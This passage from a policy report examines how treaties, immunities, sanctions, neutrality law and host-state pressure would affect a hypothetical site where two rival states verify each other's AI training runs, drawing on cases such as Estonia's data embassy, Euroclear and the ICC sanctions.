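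A statute is quicker to use than a treaty, because A and B could apply under a law that already exists. But the host's parliament can repeal it without asking anyone, perhaps with effect from the next day. To end a treaty by itself, the host must give notice, as Luxembourg would have to with Estonia and Monaco, and the guest then has a year or two to leave. A and B might reasonably use a statute for a spare copy of the register of hashes, but they should want a treaty before sending weights to a Gulf state or any other host. Saudi Arabia's draft would allow a combination, with a domestic law supplying the general rules and a treaty fixing them for one guest.

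### From storing data to running AI

The World Economic Forum distinguishes between data at rest, which sit on a disk, and data in use, which a computer is processing. A guest state can protect data at rest without relying on the host. Estonia could encrypt a backup before sending it and keep the key in Tallinn, so that anyone who stole the disks could not read them. But a chip that repeats one of A's training steps normally needs the weights in readable form, so their secrecy during the check depends much more on the treaty, the walls and the guards.

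Confidential computing can narrow this gap. The World Economic Forum recommends it for sensitive work, although Harack would not rely on it against the strongest states. The newer data embassies that the white paper describes include computing, but only "for non-sensitive data". Re-executing a frontier training run would involve highly sensitive data.

The white paper proposes a voluntary framework to help governments negotiate these arrangements. It covers political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. Much of its advice would apply directly to a verification site, including that hosts and guests should log every request for access, have an independent body such as a joint commission review the records, and rehearse moving the work to another location. It also warns that "weak observability can defeat strong paper protections". A guest that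 can't see what is happening at the site may never learn that the host has broken its promise.

The World Economic Forum also suggests time-limited guarantees in case the host's own demand for computing rises. A site with 1,000 AI chips might draw more than a megawatt, counting its servers and cooling, and in a shortage some of the host's voters would want that electricity. The Estonian agreement gives the site priority if communications fail, but not if power does. A and B could borrow a clause giving the site priority for power from the CTBTO's agreement with Austria.

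Other parts of the advice fit less well. The framework suggests that governments might start with trusted political allies, but a host that was a trusted ally of A would be unacceptable to B.

### Two rivals and one machine

Suppose A and B rent one room and put a single machine in it. The treaty would first have to name the machine's owner. If A owned it, the Estonian terms would let A's engineers enter whenever they liked and would give B no rights. A could replace a component overnight with the full protection of the treaty. If B owned the machine, A would have the same problem.

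Joint ownership is fairer, but it raises problems that the existing texts do not address. Say the machine repeats step 412,000 of A's training run and writes "no match" in its log. The Estonian treaty protects data stored "by the Republic of Estonia", but here a jointly approved program has written the entry on a jointly owned disk, so A and B could each claim it. A might argue that the log reveals details of its training and belongs in its own archives. If the agreement ended the next day, the host would have to decide who got the disk, which a neutral country would not want to do.

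A treaty could avoid the problem by defining the log as a joint archive that nobody may open, alter or remove without the consent of both states. Each state would also receive an identical copy of each entry as soon as the machine wrote it. The weights and training data that A brought in would remain A's archives.

The treaty would also need two authorised representatives, one from A and one from B. Host officials and anyone from A or B could enter only if both representatives agreed. This would stop A from inviting in the police of a friendly host. But B could also block an urgent repair by recalling its representative and refusing to name another. The treaty could therefore let the machine erase itself if either side had no representative for a fixed period, before anyone entered to repair it.

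With these changes the agreement would no longer look much like Estonia's. It would be a three-way treaty with joint control, close to the modified version of Camp Zeist but with no fixed end. The parties could instead give a neutral operator ownership of the machine and the power to consent to entry. That operator would then need its own legal status, so the parties would be back to the option of an international body.

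### Two rooms and a link between them

A and B could each rent a room in the same building, under separate treaties, and connect the rooms by cable. This arrangement is hypothetical, but it fits the existing treaties much better. Luxembourg already has separate treaties with two states, although neither treaty provides for a link between the two states' facilities. Each room would have one owner and one authorised representative, and everything stored in it would be that state's archive.

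There would be two logs, which would mostly remove the question of the joint log. When A submitted a hash, both rooms would record it, and each would add a digital signature, a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. If A later changed its copy, B could produce its own copy with A's signature on it. A police raid on one room would leave the record in the other intact.

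The rooms could also draw the training steps at random without a neutral official. Each would send the other a hash of a long random number and reveal the number only after both hashes had arrived, so neither side could adjust its number to the other's. If A received the other side's number first, it could still work out which steps would be selected and refuse to reveal its own number if it disliked them. The agreement would have to treat that refusal as a failed check.

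The paired version has no independent record of what was sent. If A claims that it sent a hash on Tuesday and B claims that nothing came, their logs disagree and nobody else knows who is right. A third recorder could settle this by receiving a copy of everything on the cable through a simple signal splitter that both sides had inspected. A third party could look after the recorder. It would hold only hashes and signatures, so a leak would do little damage.

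The cable also needs legal protection. If it ran along a corridor, it would pass through the host's space. Each treaty could define the cable as part of the premises, or the rooms could share a wall with the fibre running straight through it. But with a shared wall, B's engineers might pick up stray signals from A's chips. The promise of inviolability in Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg restrains Luxembourg's officials but does not forbid another guest to listen. Both rooms would therefore need shielding, and each treaty should forbid the guest to spy on its neighbour.

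Re-execution is harder to fit into this plan. If the trusted cluster were in A's room, B could not inspect it without A's consent, and A could tamper with it much as it could at home, though the host rather than A would control the building's electricity and the visas. If the cluster were in B's room, A would be sending its weights to a place where B's engineers could copy them and the host's police could not intervene. Even if B's machine recalculated only a single disputed operation, B would get a fragment of A's model.

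The parties could solve this with a third room between the other two, under a joint treaty. A and B would both have to consent before anyone entered, and the cluster would hold secrets only during a check. The rooms on either side would keep the logs, keys and spare parts. The three-way treaty would still be difficult to negotiate, but A and B could open their own rooms and start recording hashes during the talks.

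According to 24hod.sk, the United Kingdom and Norway are looking into holding each other's data in reciprocal digital embassies. A and B might also consider hosting each other's servers this way. Each would then hesitate to raid the other's servers for fear of losing its own. But this would deter raids only if both sites were about equally valuable, and a cluster holding A's weights might be worth far more than anything B had placed in A. The exchange would also put each machine back in a rival's territory.

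Separate treaties with one host could come to differ. Estonia would have 24 months to leave Luxembourg, while Monaco would have 12, although they rent the same kind of space from the same landlord. If a host under pressure gave notice only to B, A would keep its room and its records while B had to move out. Both treaties should have the same terms and duration, and notice to one state should count as notice to the other.

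## What protects the site from seizure, in peace and in war

The agreements for CERN, Camp Zeist and Estonia's servers take much of their wording from older, general treaties. None of these treaties would automatically cover a verification site, because each protects a particular kind of owner, such as an embassy or the United Nations. But A and B would start from the treaties when drafting a new agreement, and a court would probably use them to fill gaps in it. How much the treaties help depends on who is trying to get the hardware or data.

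### Host police with a warrant

Suppose a prosecutor in the host state suspects a technician at the site of selling secrets, and a judge signs a search warrant. At an ordinary data centre, the police could go in and copy the disks.

Article 22 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations would protect a computer housed in an embassy. It makes the building inviolable and protects it and the property inside from search, requisition, attachment and execution. Article 24 makes the mission's archives inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be", so a disk has the same protection outside the embassy as inside it. Article 22 has no exception that lets the host enter because of a fire or a crime. If the host thinks diplomats are misusing the building, it can expel them or break off relations. Even then, and even in a war, Article 45 requires the host to respect and protect the premises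 and archives.

Ecuador broke Article 22 in April 2024, when its police climbed into the Mexican embassy in Quito and took away Jorge Glas, a former vice-president with corruption convictions, to whom Mexico had just granted asylum. Ecuador argued that Mexico was abusing its embassy to shelter a criminal. Mexico sued at the International Court of Justice, which declined to order interim measures in May because Ecuador had promised to leave the embassy alone. By then Glas was in an Ecuadorian prison. A host state could likewise raid a verification site, copy A's weights, and then avoid interim measures by promising to leave the site alone.

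Article 24 also offers little protection after a leak. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court let lawyers for the exiled Chagos islanders use as evidence a cable from the American embassy in London that WikiLeaks had published. The court allowed it because nobody had shown that the leak came from the embassy's own archive. The islanders still lost their case.

The usual model for an international body is the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. It makes UN premises and archives inviolable and protects UN property, "wherever located and by whomsoever held", from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other interference. The United Nations can waive its immunity from lawsuits, but no waiver extends to measures of execution, such as seizing property to enforce a judgment. The United States and China are both parties, so if the verification site belonged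 to the United Nations, these rules would bind them as well as the host.

The Convention has no exception for tax debts. In December 2025, however, Israeli police and city officials entered the East Jerusalem compound of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, over what the city called unpaid property tax. The agency reported that they cut communications and took furniture and computer equipment. The United Nations protested that the compound was inviolable, but it could not keep the police out.

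### A creditor with a judgment

Suppose an oil company wins an arbitration against state A, and A refuses to pay. The company looks for A's property abroad and finds 1,000 AI chips in Geneva, worth perhaps tens of millions of dollars. It asks a Swiss court to seize them.

The fullest written rules are in the UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property, which the General Assembly adopted in 2004. Before judgment, a court may not attach a state's property unless the state has agreed or has set the property aside to pay the claim. After judgment, the court may also attach property if the creditor proves that the state uses it, or intends to use it, commercially ("for other than government non-commercial purposes"). That property must be in the court's own country and have some connection with the part of the state that lost the case.

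Article 21 lists property that a court may not treat as commercial without the state's consent, including embassy bank accounts, military property, central bank property, and state archives that are not for sale. A's training records might count as state archives if A's government owned them, but a company's records probably would not.

The Convention is not in force. It needs 30 states to join, and only about two dozen had done so by the mid-2020s. China has signed but not ratified it, and the United States has not signed. Courts still use parts of it as evidence of customary law, which binds states without a treaty. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had acted unlawfully by allowing a legal charge on Villa Vigoni, a German cultural centre on Lake Como, for relatives of Greek victims of a Nazi massacre. The charge was unlawful because Germany used the villa for cultural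 exchange, a governmental and non-commercial purpose.

Checking a rival's claims under a treaty is at least as governmental as running a cultural centre. But if A rented its chips to a drug company between checks, a creditor could argue that they were in commercial use and so open to seizure. The parties should therefore forbid any outside work, even if leaving the chips idle seems expensive.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which holds deposits for central banks, has stronger protection. Its charter, which Switzerland granted by treaty in 1930, makes the bank, its property and the funds entrusted to it immune "in time of peace and in time of war" from expropriation, requisition, seizure, confiscation and similar measures. Its 1987 headquarters agreement with Switzerland also protects deposits from attachment and freezing unless the bank agrees. Its immunity from jurisdiction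 is narrower, because customers and trading partners can sue it over financial transactions.

Creditors tested these rules after Argentina defaulted in 2001. NML Capital, an investment fund with unpaid judgments against Argentina, tried to attach deposits that the Argentine central bank held at the BIS. The creditors complained that Argentina was using the BIS to hide its reserves from them. In 2010 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the BIS's immunity. The same wording in a verification treaty would protect whatever A entrusted to the site, and a court would not need to examine how A used the site.

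### A foreign court that orders the operator to disclose data

A court can sometimes get data without sending anyone to the building. In 2013 an American judge ordered Microsoft to hand over a customer's emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused and won on appeal in 2016. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The Irish police had no part in the case, so a promise by Ireland to keep its officials out of the server room would not have protected the emails.

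The same thing could happen at a verification site if a cloud company from state B owned or ran the machines. A court in B could order the company to copy A's records, and an engineer could do it from B. The host might have a law against this. Switzerland, for example, makes it a crime to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. The company would then have to choose which country's law to break, and it would probably have more to lose at home.

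*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) notes that both the United States and China have laws compelling their companies to hand over data stored abroad. The paper examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. These are rough estimates from public announcements up to 2024, and more than half of the projects had no identifiable operator. Still, A and B would have to check who ran a data centre as carefully as they checked which country it was in.

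A private company's equipment also has less protection against other threats. A company has no immunity of its own, so police can search its machines and its creditors can seize them. If it goes bankrupt, a liquidator can sell them. The 2004 Convention treats a company as part of the state only to the extent that it is actually exercising sovereign authority, and renting out chips is a commercial service. A contract with A or B would not change this, because it can't bind the host's police or courts.

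Putting the company's chips in protected premises would help against some of these threats. The *Agreement concerning a Scottish trial in the Netherlands* (1998), between the Dutch and British governments, barred the seizure of even private property on the court's premises unless the registrar consented. But such a clause cannot stop the company from obeying a court in its home country. It would be safer for the states or an international body to own the machines, and for no outside company to have remote access or the encryption keys.

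An international body is not safe from foreign courts either, because a headquarters agreement binds only the host. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), Indian villagers and fishermen sued an arm of the World Bank in Washington over a power plant it had financed. The US Supreme Court held that American legislation gives such organisations only the same immunity as foreign states, which does not cover commercial activity. A and B would therefore need to promise the body full immunity in their own courts through its founding treaty.

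### The host government acts by decree or statute

A government may be able to get out of an inconvenient agreement by changing its own law. In 2008 Russia leased a plot near Australia's Parliament House for a new embassy. In June 2023, on the advice of its security services, the Australian government introduced a bill to cancel the lease, and parliament passed it the same day. The Vienna Convention protects buildings that a state uses for its mission, but Russia had not yet moved in. In November 2025 the High Court of Australia upheld the law but found that Russia was entitled to compensation.

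A verification site would be similarly exposed during construction. Its agreement should protect the land and equipment from the day the host hands over the land. Compensation would be a poor substitute, since A and B could easily afford another building but might not find another country that both accepted.

The 1946 Convention deals with decrees by forbidding interference with UN property through "executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action". The Camp Zeist treaty used almost the same words and also required the Dutch authorities to make sure nobody took any part of the premises from the court without its consent. The *Agreement on the hosting of data and information systems* between Estonia and Luxembourg has no such wording. It rules out requisition but does not expressly rule out expropriation, where the state takes over ownership.

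Even the broad wording is only a promise between states. In many countries, a court must apply a clear new statute even if it breaks a treaty. If the host passed such a statute to seize the machines, the guest state could take the host to arbitration where the agreement allowed it, but the local court would not give the machines back.

### A freeze under sanctions

A host can also immobilise property, which means leaving it in place and forbidding anyone to use or move it. The largest example is in Brussels.

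When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia's central bank kept much of its foreign reserves at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. The EU banned transactions with those reserves, and Euroclear stopped carrying out the central bank's instructions. In *The Euroclear Saga*, Balliauw (2026) puts the holdings at about €185 billion and finds it a mystery that Moscow did not bring most of the money home before the invasion.

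Russia still owns the reserves, but the EU takes much of what they earn. As Russia's bonds mature or pay interest, the cash builds up at Euroclear, which invests it. These investments earned €3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 200 Milliarden Euro* (2026). Most of the profit goes to the EU, which uses it to support Ukraine. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) reports five payments since July 2024, totalling €8 billion.

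At first, all EU members had to agree every six months to renew the freeze. In December 2025 they replaced this arrangement, by majority vote, with the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025). It forbids any transfer of the central bank's assets until Russia ends the war and pays enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without harm to the EU's economy, and until its actions no longer pose a serious economic risk to the EU. The Commission, the EU's executive, must review the measures every year. The regulation leaves ownership of the assets unchanged but treats the accumulated cash as belonging to the financial institutions, which lets the EU use the profits without claiming to take Russian property.

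While the regulation is in force, it also bars courts in the EU from enforcing any judgment or arbitration award that Russia obtains over the freeze. The central bank can still ask a court to review whether an institution's failure to pay was lawful. If an EU host froze a verification site under a similar regulation, A might win the arbitration provided for in its treaty but be unable to enforce the award anywhere in the EU.

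### Whether the freeze is lawful

Both sides accept that a central bank's reserves are normally immune from foreign courts, but they disagree about whether the same rule applies to foreign governments. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Recent Scholarship on Sovereign Immunity from Executive Measures* (2025) treats immunity from courts as settled customary law and immunity from executive measures as an open question. Janig's *State immunity from non-judicial measures of constraint* notes that scholars only recently began to address the question.

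Supporters of the EU's freeze can argue that the 2004 Convention does not cover it, because the Convention restricts seizures "in connection with a proceeding before a court" and governments imposed the freeze without a lawsuit. They can also defend it as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. Countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible, and a freeze can be lifted.

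The Russian central bank argues that the freeze violates its property rights, its access to justice and the immunity of states and their central banks, according to Interfax's *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court* (2026). The immunity argument has some force, because it would be odd if a minister could block an account with a signature when a judge could not do so after a full trial. The defence that the freeze is a lawful countermeasure is also uncertain, because Russia invaded Ukraine, not the EU, and lawyers disagree about whether states that are not the direct victim may take countermeasures.

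The central bank also objects that the EU adopted the regulation by majority vote, using an emergency power over economic policy. The bank considers the regulation a sanction, for which the EU treaties require unanimity (O'Kane, 2026, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*). Some EU lawyers share the concern. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the measure is foreign policy and exceeds the power the EU relied on.

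The EU's Court of Justice has given the freeze some indirect support. On 11 June 2026 it rejected an appeal by Russia's National Settlement Depository, which holds securities for Russian investors. *Sanctions 2026* (Ostrovskis, Cauvin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court held that an asset freeze is a temporary and reversible precaution and does not become permanent merely because it lasts a long time. But the depository is not a central bank, so the judgment does not settle the question of immunity.

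Confiscating Russia's central bank reserves looks harder to justify than freezing them, because confiscation is not temporary, though no international court has ruled on either. Ukrainian Victory's *Make Russia Pay* (2024), an advocacy paper, argues that states may do whatever international law does not forbid, and that it does not forbid confiscating these reserves. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Legal Possibilities of Using Russian Central Bank Assets* (2025) records the opposing view that state immunity protects them, and also the view that a war of aggression can justify taking them.

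### Where the Euroclear case stood in late 2026

Belgium, which hosts the assets, did more than anyone to prevent the EU from going further. In late 2025 the Commission wanted to use the immobilised assets to finance a large loan to Ukraine. The Belgian government feared that Russia would sue for hundreds of billions of euros and that Belgium would have to pay. Balliauw explains that Belgium was particularly worried about its 1989 investment treaty with the Soviet Union, which Russia inherited and can use to take expropriation claims to arbitration. The other governments did not give Belgium the guarantees it wanted, and in December the EU decided to borrow the money itself.

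This suggests that an old investment treaty can help protect a foreign state's property by making confiscation expensive for the host. But the protection may not last. Ostrovskis and colleagues report that the Commission has urged the member states concerned to end their investment treaties with Russia.

Russia has fought back in its own courts. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the central bank damages of 18.2 trillion roubles, about €200 billion. Euroclear lost an appeal in July and another on 22 October (News, *Russian court rejects Euroclear appeal over $250 billion frozen-assets ruling*, 2026). The ruling allows the bank to pursue payment in Russia or an allied country (The Brussels Times, *Moscow court moves to recover €217 billion from Euroclear*, 2026). Euroclear has sued in Belgium to block enforcement there (Landauro, *Euroclear sues Russian central bank over €220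 billion damages claim*). The dispute cost the company €233 million in the first nine months of 2026, including €162 million set aside for claims in Russian courts.

The EU's courts have not yet decided the central bank's challenge to the December regulation. In September the bank also challenged an EU regulation that stops it from recovering the money it won in Moscow, according to Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

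By November, some governments and members of the European Parliament wanted to reconsider using Russia's assets, and one proposal was to move them from Euroclear to another European custodian. Euroclear managing director Edwin De Pauw told a parliamentary hearing on 19 November that there had been "no viable suggestions" that dealt with the risks, according to Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026). The EU has reserved the right to use the assets if Russia does not pay reparations. After almost five years, Russia still owned its reserves but could not use them.

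The line between freezing assets and taking them is already less clear than it sounds. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, has said that if Russia seizes property from a securities depository such as Euroclear, the depository can use Russian assets immobilised in the EU to cover the loss (The Star's *Euroclear can offset its assets seized by Russia with Russia's assets* (2025)).

### What a freeze would do to a verification site

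Suppose the host joins sanctions against A and bans anyone from using or moving A's property. The police stay outside, as promised, and A still owns its chips, but its engineers can't repair them or take them home, and the checks stop. If a check is under way, the weights may be stuck in the building too. Unlike the cash frozen at Euroclear, which earns interest, AI chips lose value every year.

Ownership by an international body would help, but a freeze can also affect property belonging to someone other than its target. BCS, a Russian bank, held securities at Euroclear through the National Settlement Depository. When the EU sanctioned the depository in 2022, the bank's securities were frozen too. Reuters' *Belgian court rules country's treasury department lacks authority* reports that BCS asked for their release in July 2024 and that Belgium refused. In September 2026 Belgium's highest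 administrative court found that the official who refused had lacked the authority to do so, but it did not order the release. A's chips could be frozen in the same way if the site's operator were sanctioned.

The agreement should therefore name freezing, as the BIS headquarters agreement does. A general ban on "any other form of interference", as in the 1946 Convention, probably covers a freeze, but the host could dispute that. Estonia's agreement protects its equipment from "legal process", but a government could also argue that an executive order is not legal process.

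Strongly worded protections would not stop the body from excluding one of its members. In March 2022 the BIS suspended the Russian central bank's access to its services and meetings, saying it would not be used to get around sanctions. At a verification body, A and B should each be able to veto such a suspension.

### A state at war

A war between A and B would not automatically involve the host. If the host stayed neutral, the main treaty would be Hague Convention V of 1907, on neutral countries in land warfare. Article 1 makes neutral territory inviolable, so neither A nor B could lawfully send soldiers or missiles to the site. The Convention formally applies only if every country fighting is a party. The United States and China are parties, but Britain never ratified it, so the treaty might not apply if Britain joined the war. Even then, most lawyers consider its main rules binding as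 customary law.

Neutrality also gives the host duties. Under Article 3, a country at war may not set up a radio station or similar equipment on neutral soil to communicate with its forces. It also may not use such equipment that it installed before the war "for purely military purposes" if the equipment was not open for public messages. Article 5 requires the host to prevent both. Under Article 8, however, the host does not have to stop countries at war from using telephone and telegraph lines that belong to it or to private companies. If it does restrict their use, Article 9 requires it to apply the restrictions equally to both sides.

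The United States enforced similar duties while it was neutral in the First World War. In 1914 President Woodrow Wilson banned unneutral messages, and the navy sent censors to a powerful radio station that a German-owned company ran at Sayville, on Long Island. The navy took over the station in July 1915. If a host in a future war suspected that A's room was sending military data, it could cite this precedent for entering the room, even if it had promised to treat the room as inviolable.

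Hague Convention V has little on requisition. Article 19 limits the power of a country at war to take railway equipment that comes from a neutral country, and lets the neutral country keep an equal amount of the warring country's equipment if necessary. Both must pay compensation. The Convention neither gives a host a similar right to take computers nor expressly forbids it. A host that had lost access to imported chips might be tempted to extend the railway rule to computers.

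The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) applies these rules to computers. A group of international lawyers wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, and it binds no government. Its rules bar countries at war from attacking computer infrastructure in neutral territory by cyber means and from using that infrastructure to attack each other. Its definition of neutral infrastructure includes civilian equipment owned by a country at war, so A's chips could qualify. A neutral country must not knowingly allow anyone to misuse such equipment for the war. If the host fails to stop serious misuse, the side it harms may take the steps necessary to end it, including cyber operations.

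This creates a problem for a host that has promised not to look inside. The manual's experts disagreed about whether a neutral country must actively monitor the networks on its territory. If it must, B could tell the host that A was using its room for targeting and demand an inspection, while A insisted that the room was inviolable. Joint control by A and B would make such misuse harder and give the host a better reason to stay out.

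Protection from the host also doesn't help if an enemy controls the owner. After German troops occupied Prague in March 1939, German officials forced the Czechoslovak national bank to order a transfer of about 23 tonnes of gold to Germany's central bank. The gold was in London in an account held by the BIS, which carried out the order because it was formally valid. An invader that controlled A's government might similarly order A's representative to hand over the site's encryption keys.

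### Whether a referee counts as military use

A referee that checks a training limit does not guide weapons or carry orders to troops, so it would be hard to class it as a station for communicating with armed forces under Article 3. Its connection would be closed to public messages, which meets one condition of the rule on existing equipment, but its purpose would not be purely military. It would also probably not be a lawful military target, because such a target has to make an effective contribution to military action and destroying it has to bring a definite advantage.

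The answer could depend on the model being checked. If A uses the site to confirm that a new military AI system complies with the agreement, and A's generals then deploy it, B could argue that the check helped A's war effort. That argument would be weak if both sides received the same result at the same time, but strong if A's staff used the trusted cluster to run the military model for their own purposes.

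Calling its chips military property would help A against creditors in peacetime, because the 2004 Convention protects such property, but in a war the label would make the site look less like neutral civilian infrastructure. The parties would do better to describe the site as a civilian treaty facility, forbid any other use, and rely on express immunity from creditors.

### Threats against the three legal forms

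In this table, "blocked" means that the agreement forbids the act, though the host might not obey. The first column assumes that the body has terms like CERN's and owns the equipment. The others assume the terms of Camp Zeist and of Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg, without the changes suggested for A and B.

| Threat | International body | Single-purpose enclave | Data embassy |
|---|---|---|---|
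| Host police with a warrant | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked inside the rented room; open for power and cooling plant outside it |
| Creditor with a judgment | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked for equipment the guest state owns; partly blocked for a company's |
| Foreign court ordering disclosure | Partly blocked: other countries' courts need not follow the host's promise | Partly blocked, for the same reason | Partly blocked: the guest has state immunity, but a private contractor does not |
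| Host decree or statute | Partly blocked: the host keeps a security exception | Partly blocked: the host keeps a security exception | Partly blocked: no express ban on expropriation |
| Freeze under sanctions | Partly blocked: only general wording covers it | Partly blocked: general wording, with a security exception | Open: no clause mentions freezing |
| State at war | Partly blocked by the host's neutrality | Partly blocked by the host's neutrality | Partly blocked, and weaker if the guest is at war and uses the room for military work |

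## How a host state can be pressured without any seizure

A host state could honour every promise of inviolability and still stop a check, because it controls the electricity supply, the border and residence permits. A great power could push the host to use that control, or it could directly pressure the site's staff, its bank or the maker of its chips.

The earlier example shows what each kind of pressure would do. The site's 1,000 chips need about 14.5 days to repeat a 0.1% sample of state A's training run, and the pressure starts on the sixth day.

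### Electricity, cables and spare parts

Suppose the host's energy ministry tells the grid operator to disconnect large users because of a shortage. The site runs on its generators until the diesel runs out, and then the chips stop. A's weights are lost from memory, but the site has already logged the results of the finished steps, so it loses at most the step in progress, or about 21 minutes of work. One power cut therefore does little harm, but a series of them could keep the check from ever finishing, which would benefit A if it was about to fail the check.

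Cutting the data cables stops the hashes from A's current training runs from reaching the register, though the check can continue if A has brought its checkpoints on disks. A can sign the hashes and deliver them later, but nobody can then confirm that A made them on the day it claims, and A may have used the gap to alter its records.

Customs officers can hold a replacement chip while they examine its paperwork. Large clusters break down often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. At that rate, a site with 1,000 chips would have about seven during a two-week customs check. Many interruptions need only a restart, so a shelf of spares would probably keep the site running through one check, but not through years of delays at the border.

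Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that host governments may also have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it runs a facility. It warns that a country hosting American data centres could gain leverage over Washington because moving them is costly. A site with 1,000 chips would be cheap to move by comparison, but A and B might need years to agree on another country, so even a lawful notice to leave would give the host some bargaining power. A 24-month notice period, as in Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg, would not disrupt a two-week check, but it could force A and B to renegotiate where every later check takes place.

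### Visas and the United Nations in New York

If nobody may enter the site unless representatives of both A and B agree, the host can halt the check by refusing one person a visa. The United States hosts the United Nations headquarters under a 1947 agreement that forbids American authorities to impede the travel of people invited there on UN business, yet it has refused visas to some of them.

In November 1988 Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), applied for a US visa to address the UN General Assembly. The US secretary of state, George Shultz, refused it because, he said, Arafat condoned and supported terrorism. The State Department relied on a condition that Congress attached when it approved the 1947 agreement. The condition preserved the US right to keep foreigners out for reasons of national security. The UN's legal counsel concluded that the refusal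 broke the agreement. The General Assembly deplored the refusal by 151 votes to two and moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where Arafat spoke on 13 December, 17 days after the refusal.

In August 2025, the United States again denied or revoked the visas of Palestinian officials, including President Mahmoud Abbas, before the General Assembly. The State Department accused the Palestinian leadership of failing to renounce terrorism and of pursuing cases against Israel in international courts. Critics again cited the headquarters agreement. This time the Assembly stayed in New York and voted 145 to five to let Abbas speak by video.

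The members of the International Criminal Court (ICC) moved their 2026 assembly from New York to The Hague partly because of visa restrictions on some delegations and representatives of non-governmental organisations, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties to be held* (2026).

A check can't be moved or held online as easily as a meeting, because it depends on machines that both states have inspected, and a representative attending by video can't feel whether a seal is loose. If the host refused B's inspector a visa on the sixth day, the check would have to wait for another inspector or finish without one, and B would then have a reason to reject the result.

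### Lawsuits and prosecutions against staff

The host's prosecutors could also charge a technician with a crime. Staff immunity usually covers what people do in their work, so the charge would probably concern something else, such as unpaid tax. If the charge were spying, immunity would depend on whether copying a particular file was part of the technician's job.

That decision can take years. In 1995 Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who monitored the independence of judges for the United Nations, gave a magazine an interview about Malaysia's courts. Several companies sued him for defamation there. The UN Secretary-General said that he had spoken in his official role and was immune, but the Malaysian courts let the case go ahead. In 1999 the International Court of Justice ruled that he was immune and that the government should have told its courts about the Secretary-General's finding.

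A single arrest could stop the check in the example if the technician was one of the few people A and B had both approved to run the machines. It could also affect later checks, because the remaining staff would know that they too might be arrested if they annoyed the host.

### Covert access and Crypto AG

A host that wanted A's secrets would have good reason to let the check run smoothly. Switzerland's best-known spying scandal shows how a host might get those secrets without entering the site.

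Crypto AG, a company near Zug, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, many of which trusted it because it was Swiss. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company. They had weaknesses built into some machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the 1990s and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed this in February 2020.

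That November the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee reported that the country's foreign intelligence service had known about the weak machines since 1993 and had later used them to collect information. The committee considered this lawful, because Swiss law let the service work with foreign partners to gather intelligence about other countries. But the committee criticised the service for leaving ministers uninformed for years.

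An embassy's messages could be read without a break-in because its cipher machine was already weakened when it arrived. A verification site could face the same danger if it bought its locks, power supplies or network equipment from local firms. The check would still finish on time with a correct verdict, and A might learn decades later that its weights had leaked. China would have particular reason to worry about Swiss equipment, since American intelligence benefited from Switzerland's reputation for neutrality for almost half a century.

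### American sanctions on the court in The Hague

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. Its headquarters agreement with the Netherlands makes its premises inviolable, but the United States has disrupted its work without any breach of that promise.

The United States sanctions International Criminal Court officials under Executive Order 14203, which President Donald Trump signed on 6 February 2025. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block property and transactions after declaring a national emergency. The first target was the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* lists later sanctions on four judges in June 2025, two more judges and both deputy prosecutors in August, and others in December.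 By August 2026 the sanctions list included the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and nine of its 18 judges, according to Associated Press' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court’s president* (2026).

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026) explains that Americans and American companies may now deal with the court only under a licence or an exemption. The main licence allows normal operations, including salaries and rent, until 7 April 2027. Another covers some telecommunications and office software.

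The American government objects that the court has claimed power over citizens of countries that never joined it. The court opened an investigation that could have covered American forces in Afghanistan, and it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. The Standard's *US sanctions ICC president, senior trial lawyer in latest attack on court* points out that the court's founding treaty does let it prosecute citizens of non-member countries for crimes on a member's territory. The court calls the sanctions an attack on its independence. They were imposed even though it had already given low priority to the allegations against American forces.

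### How the sanctions reach people and services in The Hague

Companies outside the United States often comply with American orders too. Such an order does not bind a Dutch bank as it binds Microsoft, but the bank needs American firms to make international payments, and it could be sanctioned itself for supporting someone on the sanctions list.

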